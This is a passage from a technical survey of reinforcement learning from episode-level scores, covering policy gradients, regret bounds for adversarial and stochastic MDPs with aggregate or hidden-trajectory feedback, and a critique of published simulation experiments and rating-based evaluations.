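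The policy gradient shows how little information this approach needs. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and y(τ) the average score of trajectory τ. The value of the policy is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)\,y(\tau)$ over all trajectories, and $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, so

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\big[y(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[y(\tau) \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

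The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Each episode therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even if the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor any step reward. The derivation only requires the score to be a single number, so it also covers pass/fail results and grades.

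An unbiased gradient estimate can still be useless in practice. In the earlier task where an episode scores 1 only if all 20 two-way choices are correct, random play succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. Every other episode scores 0, so its gradient estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change.

After the first success, learning can be fast. If the parameters are the log-odds of the correct action at each step and the step size is 1, one success raises the probability of each correct action from 50% to 62%. The chance of getting all 20 actions right rises from one in a million to one in 13,000, so nearly all of the agent's episodes come before its first success.

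In a bandit problem, an agent that plays its best guess most of the time and a random option otherwise can achieve regret of order $N^{2/3}$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock of this kind to show that the same strategy can lead to regret exponential in H when the agent makes a sequence of choices.

Small penalties along the way can make even the exact gradient point in the wrong direction. *PC-PG* (2020) describes locks in which every correct step carries a penalty of 1/H and the best lock gives a reward of 5 at the end. With 20 steps and two actions per step, an agent that gets the first step right and then acts randomly loses about 0.1 to penalties on average and gains about 0.00001 from the final reward. The gradient therefore leads it to fail immediately and score 0, although the best policy scores 4.

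Efroni and colleagues conjecture that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, would need only polynomially many episodes if it had an exploration bonus. Later policy-optimisation algorithms with such bonuses have polynomial regret bounds, although they update the policy differently from REINFORCE.

### Rewards that change between episodes

Suppose an adversary chooses a different reward function $r_k$ for every episode before learning begins. The agent still sees its trajectory and the total score, and the transition probabilities stay the same. If $V_k^\pi$ is the value of policy π under $r_k$, regret is

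$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{N} V_k^\pi - \sum_{k=1}^{N} V_k^{\pi_k}.$$

This definition compares the agent with the single policy that does best over all N episodes. If one route earns 10 points on odd days and 0 on even days, and another earns the reverse, each averages 5. An agent that also averages 5 has no regret, although taking the better route each day would average 10.

The agent has to randomise. If it followed a deterministic rule, such as the optimistic rule for sums, an adversary who knew the rule could predict which of two routes it would take each day and make that route worth 0 and the other worth 10. The agent would earn nothing, while the better of the two routes would average at least 5.

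Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, gave the first algorithm for this problem with unknown transitions. If the agent knows the transitions, it can choose a vector x of expected visit counts at random and play the matching policy. From the score $y_k$, it can form

$$\hat r_k = y_k\, M_k^{-1} x_k, \qquad M_k = \mathbb{E}\big[x_k x_k^\top\big].$$

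The score has mean $x_k^\top r_k$, so $\hat r_k$ equals $r_k$ on average, provided $M_k$ is invertible. A single $\hat r_k$ is far too noisy to be an accurate estimate of $r_k$, but the errors largely cancel over many updates.

If the agent doesn't know the transitions, its policy will produce expected counts z that differ from the intended x. Cohen and colleagues call this problem a distorted linear bandit. The total difference between x and z is at most the sum of the agent's uncertainties about the transitions, weighted by how often the policy encounters them. Each uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. The algorithm re-estimates the transitions whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, which happens only about HSA log N times.

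The distortion biases $\hat r_k$. One remedy is to make the estimates favour uncertain policies, but the agent must then sample from a distribution for which no efficient method is available in general. Cohen and colleagues therefore also give a polynomial-time algorithm that raises its learning rate whenever a trajectory passes through poorly known transitions. A biased estimate does most harm when it has pushed the agent far from the best policy. A higher learning rate lets the agent return to it faster, and in the proof this gain cancels the bias.

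The theorem gives regret of order √N times an unspecified polynomial in H, S and A. Lancewicki and Mansour calculate that the polynomial is H⁵S⁶A^{5/2}. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this factor is about 10¹⁴, so the bound is of little practical use.

### Comparing actions by the whole episode's score

Lancewicki and Mansour avoid the large polynomial by updating the policy separately in each state. Policy optimisation usually relies on the action value $Q_h(s,a)$, the expected reward from step h onwards after taking action a in state s. An episode score doesn't show how much of the total came after step h, so the agent can't estimate Q in the usual way. They replace it with

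$$U_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{total score of the episode} \mid s_h = s,\ a_h = a\right].$$

The difference between U and Q is the expected reward before step h, given that the agent reaches s. Under a Markovian policy, this doesn't depend on the action at step h, so the values of any two actions in a state differ by the same amount under U as under Q. The standard formula for the difference between two policies' values uses only these differences between actions, so it remains correct with U in place of Q.

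In the task with four trajectories, suppose the agent chooses offers at random. Episodes with c average 0.85 and episodes with d average 0.25, so c is better by 0.6. The corresponding Q values are 0.6 − t and −t, which depend on t, a number the scores can't determine. The agent avoids this identifiability problem by using U.

The algorithm works with losses, where an episode's loss is H minus its score, and repeats these steps:

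1. It plays the current policy and observes the trajectory and the episode's loss.
2. For each state-action pair on the trajectory, it divides the loss by μ + γ, where μ is the probability that the policy visits the pair at that step and γ is a small constant. All other pairs get an estimate of 0.
3. It computes a bonus B for actions that lead to states the current policy rarely visits.
4. It multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(-\eta(\hat U - B))$, where η is the learning rate and $\hat U$ the estimate from step 2, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

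If a policy visits a pair in 1% of episodes and those episodes have an average loss of 12, the estimate without γ averages 1,200 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, so its overall mean is 12. Adding γ makes the estimate less noisy but slightly too low on average, especially for rare actions.

The bonus provides the deliberate exploration that plain policy gradients lack. The estimates are least reliable in states the current policy rarely visits, but the best policy may visit those states often. A state the policy never reaches has a local bonus of 3H, which dynamic programming propagates back to the actions that lead there. In the 20-step lock, the agent would have a reason to approach the end before it had ever succeeded.

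### Optimal regret and the counting of states

With known transitions, the regret is of order H²√(SAN) + H³√N, up to logarithms. Lancewicki and Mansour prove a lower bound of order H²√(SAN), so the algorithm is optimal up to logarithms if SA is at least H². The running example, with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, doesn't meet this condition, and the two regret terms are about 2,530√N and 8,000√N.

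The lower bound uses a task in which a random first step sends the agent to one of S states, where it stays for the rest of the episode. There it makes H separate choices among A actions and sees only the sum of their losses. An adversary can raise or lower all H losses together, so the total can fluctuate by order H. With about N/S episodes in each state, the agent can't reliably detect differences much smaller than H√(SA/N) at any step. Losing that much at each of H steps in N episodes gives regret of order H²√(SAN).

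For fixed rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(SAH³N). This is smaller than the order for changing rewards by a factor of √H, even though their agent has to learn the transitions. In the worst case, changing rewards therefore add regret that no algorithm can avoid.

With unknown transitions, the algorithm uses the highest plausible visit probabilities in place of μ. Its regret is of order H³S√(AN) + H⁴S³A.

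Comparing these bounds with others requires checking how each paper counts states. Lancewicki and Mansour let the same S states occur at every step, with rewards and transitions that may depend on the step. Many papers instead count a state separately for each step, which multiplies the number of states by H. For agents that see every step's reward and know the transitions, *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) reports an optimal order of √(HSAN), while Lancewicki and Mansour report H√(SAN). The two agree once states are counted the same way. Seeing only totals thus raises the optimal regret by a factor of H, so a 10-step task needs about 100 times as many episodes for the same average loss.

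In the table, S is the number of states available at each step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and gives sizes for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Posterior sampling and UCBVI-TS are the algorithms for fixed rewards described earlier. They also assume that rewards and transitions are the same at every step.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Rewards | Regret bound | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
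| Posterior sampling | known | fixed | (SA)^{3/2}H√N | 80,000√N |
| Policy optimisation with U | known | may change | H²√(SAN) + H³√N | 3,000√N |
| UCBVI-TS | unknown | fixed | S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√N | 2.5 million × √N |
| Policy optimisation with U | unknown | may change | H³S√(AN) | 200,000√N |
| Distorted linear bandits | unknown | may change | H⁵S⁶A^{5/2}√N | 3 × 10¹⁸√N |

A guarantee for changing rewards also covers a fixed reward, so an agent that never estimates the reward can have a better guarantee than one that does, even when the reward is fixed. But in the smaller running example, posterior sampling has the smaller regret bound of the two methods for known transitions. The bound for unknown transitions also includes a fixed term, H⁴S³A, which is 40 billion points for the task in the table. As a result, the bound gives no useful limit on regret during the first 4 billion episodes.

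This method doesn't extend easily to large state spaces, because U is generally not linear in the features of a linear MDP. Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, return to the linear-bandit approach. Their agent treats each policy's expected features as a bandit option and explores to learn which expected features are possible. They report the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves √N regret for linear MDPs with changing rewards and unknown transitions, using only total losses.

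### Logarithmic regret when losses are random

An algorithm designed for adversarial losses may be too conservative when the losses vary at random. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that handle both cases without needing the case specified in advance. Their regret grows like √N when an adversary chooses the losses, but only like log N when the losses come independently from one fixed distribution and each state has a single best action.

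Let Δ(s,a) be the gap of action a in state s, the amount an agent loses by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. Ito and colleagues scale episode losses to lie between 0 and 1 and count states separately for each step. With known transitions and random losses, one version of their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sum_{s}\ \sum_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} \frac{\log N}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

where π*(s) is the best action in state s. The agent needs about log N/Δ² trials to rule out an action with gap Δ, and each trial costs Δ. They prove a lower bound of the same form, except that it includes only states an optimal policy can reach.

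In the task with four trajectories, offer b has a gap of 0.3 and offer d has a gap of 0.6, so the sum is 5 log N. That is about 46 after 10,000 episodes and 69 after a million. The corresponding worst-case bound, again without constants and logarithms, rises from 283 to 2,828.

If two actions tie for best in any state, even one the best policy never visits, a gap is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees logarithmic regret, though the √N guarantee remains. The algorithm also tolerates some interference with otherwise random losses. If an adversary alters them by a total of C, regret is of order U + √(UC), where U is the logarithmic bound. With U = 46 and C = 100, this expression is about 114.

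The logarithmic rate depends on an estimate whose noise disappears as the agent becomes sure of its choice. If ℓ is the episode's loss and μ again denotes the probability of a visit, the agent uses

$$\ell \cdot \left( \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{visited } s \text{ and took } a]}{\mu(s,a)} - \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{visited } s]}{\mu(s)} \right).$$

The mean of the first term is the expected loss of the whole episode when the agent takes a in s, as in U. The second term subtracts the average of this expected loss over the policy's actions in s. The loss before that step cancels, so the mean of the estimate is an advantage. If the agent always takes a in s, the two terms are equal and the estimate is exactly zero, whereas an estimate of U would still fluctuate with each episode's loss.

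With unknown transitions, Ito and colleagues prove regret of order log² N for random losses and √N for adversarial ones, but both bounds include a very large fixed term. With 10 states at each of 20 steps and 4 actions, this term is about 51 billion before counting logarithmic factors, while an agent can lose at most 1 per episode on this scale. The agent also has to solve a convex optimisation problem before every episode, whereas policy optimisation updates the policy with a simple formula.

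### When the trajectory is hidden

All these methods use the trajectory to decide which actions to credit for the score. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a setting where the agent doesn't see the trajectory either. The agent submits a complete policy and receives only the episode's total score. For example, a seller might set a price for each customer and each possible level of remaining stock, then learn only the day's revenue. Rewards again come from a fixed distribution, transitions are unknown, and scores lie between 0 and 1.

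The agent could treat each of the $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies as a bandit option, with regret of order $A^{SH/2}\sqrt{N}$. Zhuo and colleagues reduce this to roughly $(AS)^H\sqrt{N}$, up to smaller factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the multiplier on $\sqrt{N}$ drops from about 10¹⁵ to 10⁸. With only two states per step, the bandit method has the smaller bound, but it has to store an index for every policy.

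The algorithm keeps a list of plausible actions for each state and step and shortens the lists in phases. It works backwards from the last step. To compare two actions in state s, it plays random plausible actions before that step and the best actions found so far after that step, changing only the action in s. The average scores then differ by the probability of reaching s times the difference between the actions' values. If random play reaches s in 1% of episodes and one action is worth 0.5 more than the other, the averages differ by 0.005. The agent can detect this difference with enough episodes, although it never learns which episodes passed through s.

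In each phase, the algorithm drops any action whose average falls too far below the best average, then halves the allowed error for the next phase. Random play may choose the action that leads to an important state only once in A attempts. This factor of A compounds at each step, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of steps, H, grows.

No algorithm can avoid exponential dependence on H. The proof uses a task with two states per step, one good and one bad. At each step, one secret action keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. An episode passes with probability ½ + ε if all H actions are correct and ½ otherwise. The label doesn't distinguish a nearly correct sequence from any other wrong one, so an agent that sees only the label faces a bandit problem with $A^H$ options. Its regret is at least of order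 $\sqrt{A^H N}$ once N exceeds $A^H$, and grows in proportion to N before that. With 4 actions and 20 steps, $A^H$ is about a trillion.

If the agent could see the trajectory, it would immediately notice the move to the bad state. It could learn all the transitions in a few hundred episodes and would then have only eight state-action pairs to compare at the last step. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same observation about the ordinary combination lock, and constructs a harder one in which random state labels hide when the agent has gone wrong. In Kausik and colleagues' lock, by contrast, the agent sees its trajectory but gets no sign of which digits are correct.

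Some tasks have enough structure to make hidden trajectories manageable. If the state is a remaining stock that can only fall, and the agent knows which actions are more likely to preserve it, the exponent in the bound's main factor is the number of stock levels instead of H. For a seller with 2 items, 20 customers and 5 prices, that factor falls from 10²⁰ to about 30 million.

### Uses that still require a reward estimate

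An agent that only adjusts its policy gives its designer less to inspect. A fitted reward might show that a driving agent gains points for short trips and loses none for harsh braking, although individual reward values can mislead because of shaping. The policy shows how the agent drives but not which part of the score it is pursuing. The designer also can't use the policy to predict the score of a new trajectory or to detect that a judge's scores don't fit any sum of step rewards.

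An agent without a reward estimate also has less to reuse in a new environment or when the designer changes the task, for instance by adding a penalty for one action. It needs new episodes to optimise its policy again. An agent with a reward estimate and the transition probabilities can plan again immediately, although the old scores may not be enough to compare every pair of policies in a new environment.

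If the reward function is fixed, an agent that sees its trajectories can store them and fit the reward later, but if it keeps regret low, it collects little data about worse policies. If the trajectories are hidden, the agent can't fit step rewards by regression unless it knows the transition probabilities. If rewards change arbitrarily, the agent can at best use the stored scores to estimate an average over past episodes, which may be wrong for the next one.

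## Simulation and benchmark evidence

Most regret bounds above become informative only after millions of episodes, so they can't predict how an algorithm will do in its first few thousand. Simulations can help, but researchers often change an algorithm to make it practical, and the regret theorem then no longer applies to the version they run. Most tests of algorithms with regret bounds are small. In several of them, simple arithmetic gives the value of the best policy, which makes the results easier to interpret.

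### Graded scores on a grid

Elahi and colleagues tested their algorithm for graded scores on an 8 by 8 grid with walls, three coins, a goal and a danger square that the agent can't leave. Each move goes in the intended direction 91% of the time and in each of the other three directions 3% of the time, so the agent slips about 4.5 times in a 50-move episode.

The grades came from a simulated judge. Elahi and colleagues wrote a rule that gives the lowest grade for ending on the danger square, a higher grade for each coin, and the top grade for collecting all three coins and reaching the goal. They then fitted the weights of the softmax model to this rule and drew the grades from the fitted model, so the judge necessarily follows the assumed model. They did 20 runs of 6,000 episodes each with four grades, and another 20 with six.

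The paper plots the average true reward against the number of episodes and concludes that the agent learns an optimal policy in both cases. However, it doesn't compare the agent with another algorithm or describe any calculation of the best possible value.

Such a calculation would be easy. The expected grade depends only on the final square and the coins collected, so the agent needs to remember only which of the three coins it has. With 64 squares and 8 possible sets of coins, there are at most 512 combinations. Dynamic programming over 50 steps and 4 moves then takes about 100,000 small calculations. It would also find the optimistic policy exactly, because the optimistic reward depends on the same information. (The running total that Chatterji and colleagues use for pass-or-fail labels is a similar summary of the past.)

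Elahi and colleagues instead planned with REINFORCE, using policies that react only to the current state. If the state is just the agent's square, such a policy can still follow a fixed route past the coins to the goal, provided the route never leaves the same square in two directions. But if the agent slips and misses a coin, it can't respond by going back for it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the weights that best fit the grades after every episode, whereas the program takes a projected gradient step towards them. The program also uses the smaller margin mentioned earlier, 10/√n. With four grades, this margin exceeds the top grade only for the first 11 episodes.

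The features as described also violate the theorem's requirement that the feature vector have length at most 1, because two of them are distances that can be as large as 14 on this grid. Dividing the features by 20 would satisfy this condition, but the weights would have to be 20 times larger to give the same grades, and the regret bound grows exponentially with the limit on the weights.

In another test, Elahi and colleagues replaced some of the grades with random ones. At a noise level of 0.1, 10% of the grades come from a uniform distribution over all levels. The agent still learns, but more slowly as the noise increases.

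This kind of noise is fairly harmless. If a share q of the grades is random, a trajectory with expected grade R receives an average grade of

$$(1-q)R + q\,\frac{L-1}{2},$$

so the order of the policies stays the same. With four grades and q = 0.1, expected grades of 0 and 3 become 0.15 and 2.85. If half the grades are random, all differences shrink by half, and the agent needs about four times as many episodes to detect them. A judge with a systematic bias, who for instance always overlooks one of the coins, would be a harder test because the best policy under the judge's grades might not be the one the designer wants.

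Elahi and colleagues also varied the constant 10 in the margin. Since this margin doesn't direct exploration, as explained earlier, a version without it would be the natural baseline.

### Pass-or-fail labels for parts of an episode

Du and colleagues study how much finer scoring helps by dividing each episode into m equal segments and giving the agent a separate score for each one. With m = 1, the agent gets the usual episode score, and with m = H, it gets a score for every step. Liu and colleagues study the same question for linear MDPs. Both groups ran their algorithms 20 times for each number of segments. The table lists their four tasks. The nine-state and three-state tasks come from Du and colleagues. The values in the last three columns follow from the rewards and transition probabilities.

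| Task | Actions | Steps | Episodes | Best value | Value of random actions | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 9 states | 5 | 100 | 30,000 | 39.6 | −23.8 | 2.4 million |
| Sums, 3 states | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 39.6 | −23.8 | 79,200 |
| Pass or fail and sums, 30 states | 6 | 24 | 20,000 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 48,000 |
| Sums, 2 states | 2 | 24 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0 | 17,750 |

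In the nine-state task, the agent starts in a neutral state and then cycles through four pairs of states. One state in each pair earns 0.5 points and the other loses 0.5. One of the five actions leads to the good state of the next pair 90% of the time, and the other four do so 10% of the time. The agent sees a label for each segment, and a pass is more likely when the segment's hidden sum of points is higher. The agent aims to maximize the total hidden sum.

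Du and colleagues report that regret falls rapidly as the number of segments increases, whether or not the agent knows the transition probabilities. When they reduce the number from 20 to 1, regret "grows explosively".

Suppose the agent makes a typical mistake. It has learned to reach the good state in three of the pairs but always heads for the bad state in the fourth. It loses about 20 points per episode, but its average total is still about 20, so it fails less than once in a million episodes. With one label per episode, the agent would probably see no failure in all 30,000 episodes, and its regret would reach about 600,000 points. With 20 labels per episode, the mistake lowers the pass rate of a typical segment from 86% to 75%. The agent can detect that difference with about 100 labels, or five episodes, from each policy.

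This result assumes the goal is to maximise the hidden sum. If regret instead counts lost passes, as Chatterji and colleagues define it, the same mistake loses less than 0.02 passes over the whole experiment.

The test supports the direction of the theory better than its exact form. The regret bound contains the factor exp(Hr/(2m)), where r is the largest step reward. In this task, the factor is about 72 billion for one segment and 3.5 for 20 segments. (The paper's discussion leaves out r = 0.5 and gives the exponents as 50 and 2.5 instead of 25 and 1.25.) Measured regret can't grow by a factor of billions, because it can't exceed 2.4 million. The matching lower bound doesn't apply to such a short experiment, since for one segment it holds only after more than 10²¹ episodes.

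The simulated agent also seems not to have used the constants from the theorem. The algorithm adds random noise to its estimated rewards, and the paper gives a formula for the size of this noise. Even in the easiest case, where every step has its own label, and with the regularisation constant λ chosen to minimise the noise, the noise in each estimated reward still has a standard deviation of at least 6 after 30,000 episodes. The true rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent with this much noise would act almost at random, and its regret would hardly depend on the number of segments. The rapid fall in regret therefore suggests that Du and colleagues used much less noise, although they mention no change and give no value for λ when describing the experiment.

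### Sums for parts of an episode

When scores were sums of rewards, Du and colleagues found that dividing each episode into more scored segments had little effect on regret in the three-state task. Regret was almost the same for small numbers of segments and slightly lower for large ones. This agrees with their regret bound, which depends on the number of segments only logarithmically.

When the transitions are known, the algorithm begins with an exploratory phase. According to the printed formula, this phase lasts at least 1,500 episodes in a task with 15 state-action pairs. The experiment has only 1,000 episodes, so an agent that followed the formula would still be exploring when it ended.

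With one score per episode, the formula gives no finite answer. Every episode visits the starting state once and the other two states 99 times in total, so adding 0.99 to all rewards in the starting state and subtracting 0.01 from all others leaves every score the same. The design can't handle reward changes that don't affect the scores, so Du and colleagues must have adapted the algorithm for m = 1, the case of ordinary episode scores.

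The finding also can't apply to every task. In the earlier example with 20 separate choices per episode, an agent that sees step rewards needs about one-twentieth as many episodes as one that sees only episode scores. The three-state task, by contrast, repeats the same few choices 100 times, so an agent can soon tell from the totals of varied policies which of the two later states is better.

Liu and colleagues report similar results for linear MDPs, with regret falling substantially as the number of segments increases for pass-or-fail labels but varying only mildly for sums. Their main task has 30 states in five layers. Two of the six actions earn 0.1 points, and the other four earn nothing. Whichever action the agent takes, it moves to a random state in the next layer.

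Actions never affect where the agent goes in this task, so it can choose the action with the highest estimated reward in each state. The experiments with unknown transitions show that the algorithm runs and learns here, but not whether it explores well when part of the environment is hard to reach. The two-state task does involve planning, because the better action also leads to the better state more often. Liu and colleagues used this task only for sums with known transitions, where their algorithm is too slow for larger tasks.

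The pass-or-fail result is also weak evidence for the exponential factor. Rewards are so small here that the factor falls only from 3.3 for one segment to 1.05 for 24. The lower bound multiplies this factor by √m, and the product is 55% larger for 24 segments than for one. The substantial fall in regret does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns the hardest tasks, but it probably has another cause.

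One possible explanation is again the noise that the algorithm adds to its estimates, because the size of that noise depends on segment length. This dependence matters in another test, in which Liu and colleagues divided episodes into four or six segments and varied their relative lengths. Equal segments gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven, especially when one segment was very long.

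Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the logistic curve for long segments. But if the four segments have 18, 2, 2 and 2 steps instead of 6 each, flatness raises the regret bound by only about 8%, while the factor that scales the noise, which depends on the longest segment, becomes six to nine times larger. The test may therefore show mainly that this algorithm explores too much when one segment is long. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments.

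### A test with hidden trajectories

Zhuo and colleagues tested an agent that sees neither its trajectory nor its step rewards. In the k-item prophet inequality, random values arrive one at a time, and the agent must immediately accept or reject each one, accepting at most k. Its policy sets a threshold for each combination of position in the sequence and number of remaining picks, and its score is the sum of the accepted values.

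Zhuo and colleagues compared their algorithm with UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm that observes every state and reward, and report that the two perform comparably. The regret bounds would suggest a large difference. With ten values, ten possible thresholds and one pick, the bound for hidden trajectories is of order 10,000√N, compared with 10√N for the best algorithms that observe everything.

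One reason may be that the score reveals much of the hidden trajectory in this task. With a single pick, the score is the accepted value. If large values can occur only late in the sequence, the agent can even infer from a large score roughly when it accepted. In the task used to prove the lower bound, the score doesn't reveal this kind of information. The prophet inequality also has the special structure described earlier, with the number of remaining picks in place of the stock. The result is encouraging for pricing and selection problems, but it doesn't extend to tasks without this structure.

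### Feedback with an unknown meaning

All the tests so far assume that the agent can tell which of two scores is better, such as a pass over a fail or a grade of 3 over a grade of 2. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. After each episode, the agent receives a signal such as a comment or a follow-up question, and it has to learn whether the signal means success or failure. The meaning can differ between users, since one person might write "thanks" when satisfied and another when giving up.

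The agent learns the meaning by checking which actions tend to precede each signal. It first finds policies that reach each possible final state as often as possible. In these states, it chooses its last action at random and learns to predict the action from the signal that follows. Let f(a) be the probability that action a succeeds. After a success and a failure, the probabilities that the agent had chosen a are

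$$\frac{f(a)}{\sum_{b} f(b)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-f(a)}{A-\sum_{b} f(b)} .$$

Suppose one of four actions succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, and the agent picks among them at random. After a success, there is a 75% chance that it took the good action. After a failure, that chance is 4%, and each of the other actions has a 32% chance. A signal that points strongly to one action therefore means success. This works only if random actions usually fail. Otherwise, the agent couldn't rule out that the signals for success and failure were swapped.

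The hidden reward is also simpler than a general episode score, because it is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the user, the final state and the last action. The signal can depend only on the user, the final state and whether the agent succeeded. A user who gets the right answer but replies in annoyance because the conversation was too long would violate this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $N^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order $\sqrt{N}$. They tested the method on a synthetic decision process and a dataset of real users' bookings, and report that it effectively learns users' personal objectives. Their main motivation is conversation with language models, where users often judge an exchange by its final answer. This evidence applies only indirectly to ordinary episode scores, because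 in their setting the agent must also interpret the signal, but assigning credit is simpler.

### Benchmarks that hide the step rewards

Much of the work on larger tasks uses methods without regret bounds. Researchers typically take a task with known step rewards, such as a simulated robot that has to run, hide these rewards, and give the agent only their total at the end of the episode. RUDDER then redistributes the total over the steps so that a standard algorithm can learn from the resulting step rewards. Tang and co-authors (2024), cited by Du and colleagues, use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to infer step rewards from the totals of segments.

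Randomised return decomposition reduces the computation needed for the regression when episodes are long. It predicts the rewards of only a random sample of steps, scales up their sum and compares the result with the episode's score. For a sample of 50 steps from an episode of 1,000, it multiplies the sum by 20.

This shortcut affects which reward function the agent learns. Suppose half of the 1,000 steps earn 1 point and the other half earn nothing, so every episode scores 500. The true reward function predicts 500 on average, but its predictions have a standard deviation of about 69 because the sample may contain too many or too few rewarded steps. A false reward function that assigns 0.5 to every step always predicts exactly 500, so it has a lower squared error than the true one. The method therefore favours rewards spread evenly over the episode, which can be easier to learn from but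 aren't necessarily correct.

High performance on such benchmarks is good evidence that neural networks can use episode totals in tasks far too large for the algorithms with regret bounds. But the scores are usually exact sums, so the benchmarks don't test what happens when a judge's score is noisy or isn't a sum. The benchmarks also usually measure the policy's performance after a given amount of training, and two agents with the same final performance can have very different regret if one crashed the robot thousands of times during training.

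### Ratings from people

Fewer tests use human judges. In the early work described above, Daniel and colleagues had a robot learn grasps from an expert's ratings, and El Asri and colleagues fitted a rating model to scores given by users of a dialogue system. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used both synthetic and human ratings. None of these studies tests an algorithm with a regret bound.

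Unlike the simulated judges above, human judges may change their standards over time. Suppose a judge becomes half a grade stricter halfway through training, and the agent mostly tries a new policy from then on. If the new policy is 0.3 grades better than the old one, it will look 0.2 grades worse. Collecting more grades of the new policy doesn't help, because none of the reward models discussed here accounts for changes in the judge's standards. The researcher could detect the drift by asking the judge to grade some of the old trajectories again.

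Repeated ratings also show how noisy a judge is. If a judge rates many trajectories twice, half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the noise variance. For example, if the second grade matches the first 60% of the time and is one level higher or lower 40% of the time, the estimated variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45 grades. Distinguishing two trajectories that differ by 0.3 grades would then take about 18 ratings of each.

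This measurement also matters for the theory, because the extra factor of H that Ren and Xie find for stored scores depends on how noisy the scores are. Without repeated ratings, nobody knows which of the two cases applies to a particular judge.

With several judges, the main risk is that some of them see mostly one kind of behaviour. If a strict judge mainly scores trajectories from late in training, the later policies look worse than they are. Assigning trajectories to judges at random turns differences in strictness into ordinary noise.

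### Measuring regret, reward recovery and transfer

Du et al. and Liu et al. plot regret at the end of training against the number or length of segments. These plots show the effect of finer scoring but not whether regret grows like √N. They could check this by comparing regret after 7,500 and 30,000 episodes. Regret should double if it grows like √N and quadruple if it grows in proportion to N. Elahi et al. plot reward over time, so they could calculate regret by subtracting each value from the optimum.

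Twenty runs are enough to estimate typical performance but not rare failures. If an agent gets permanently stuck in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 runs will show it. Such failures matter for regret because a stuck agent loses the same amount in every episode. Du and colleagues set their theorem's allowed error probability to 0.5%, and checking that rate would take several hundred runs.

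Simulations are well suited to testing whether an agent recovers the true reward, since the researcher knows it. A fair test would compare the predicted and true totals of new trajectories. Comparing individual rewards would be misleading, because they can differ without changing any episode's total. In the nine-state task, for example, every episode visits the first and second pairs of states 25 times each, so raising all rewards in the first pair by 0.3 and lowering all rewards in the second by 0.3 leaves every episode's hidden total the same. With one label per episode, there are four independent changes of this kind that the agent can never detect.

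This task could also make recovering the rewards look easier than it is. The good and bad rewards in each pair cancel out, and the regression favours small rewards, so with enough varied data the regression would settle on the true rewards. It would give the same answer even if the true rewards were 0.3 higher in the first pair and 0.3 lower in the second.

A change in the environment would expose the error. Suppose a new action lets the agent stay in the first pair for the rest of the episode. With the altered rewards, staying there averages 0.7 points per step, while cycling through all four pairs averages 0.4. An agent that relies on the learned rewards expects 0.4 either way and has no reason to stay. If it keeps cycling, it earns about 30 fewer points per episode than it would by staying, even though it had found the best policy in the original task.
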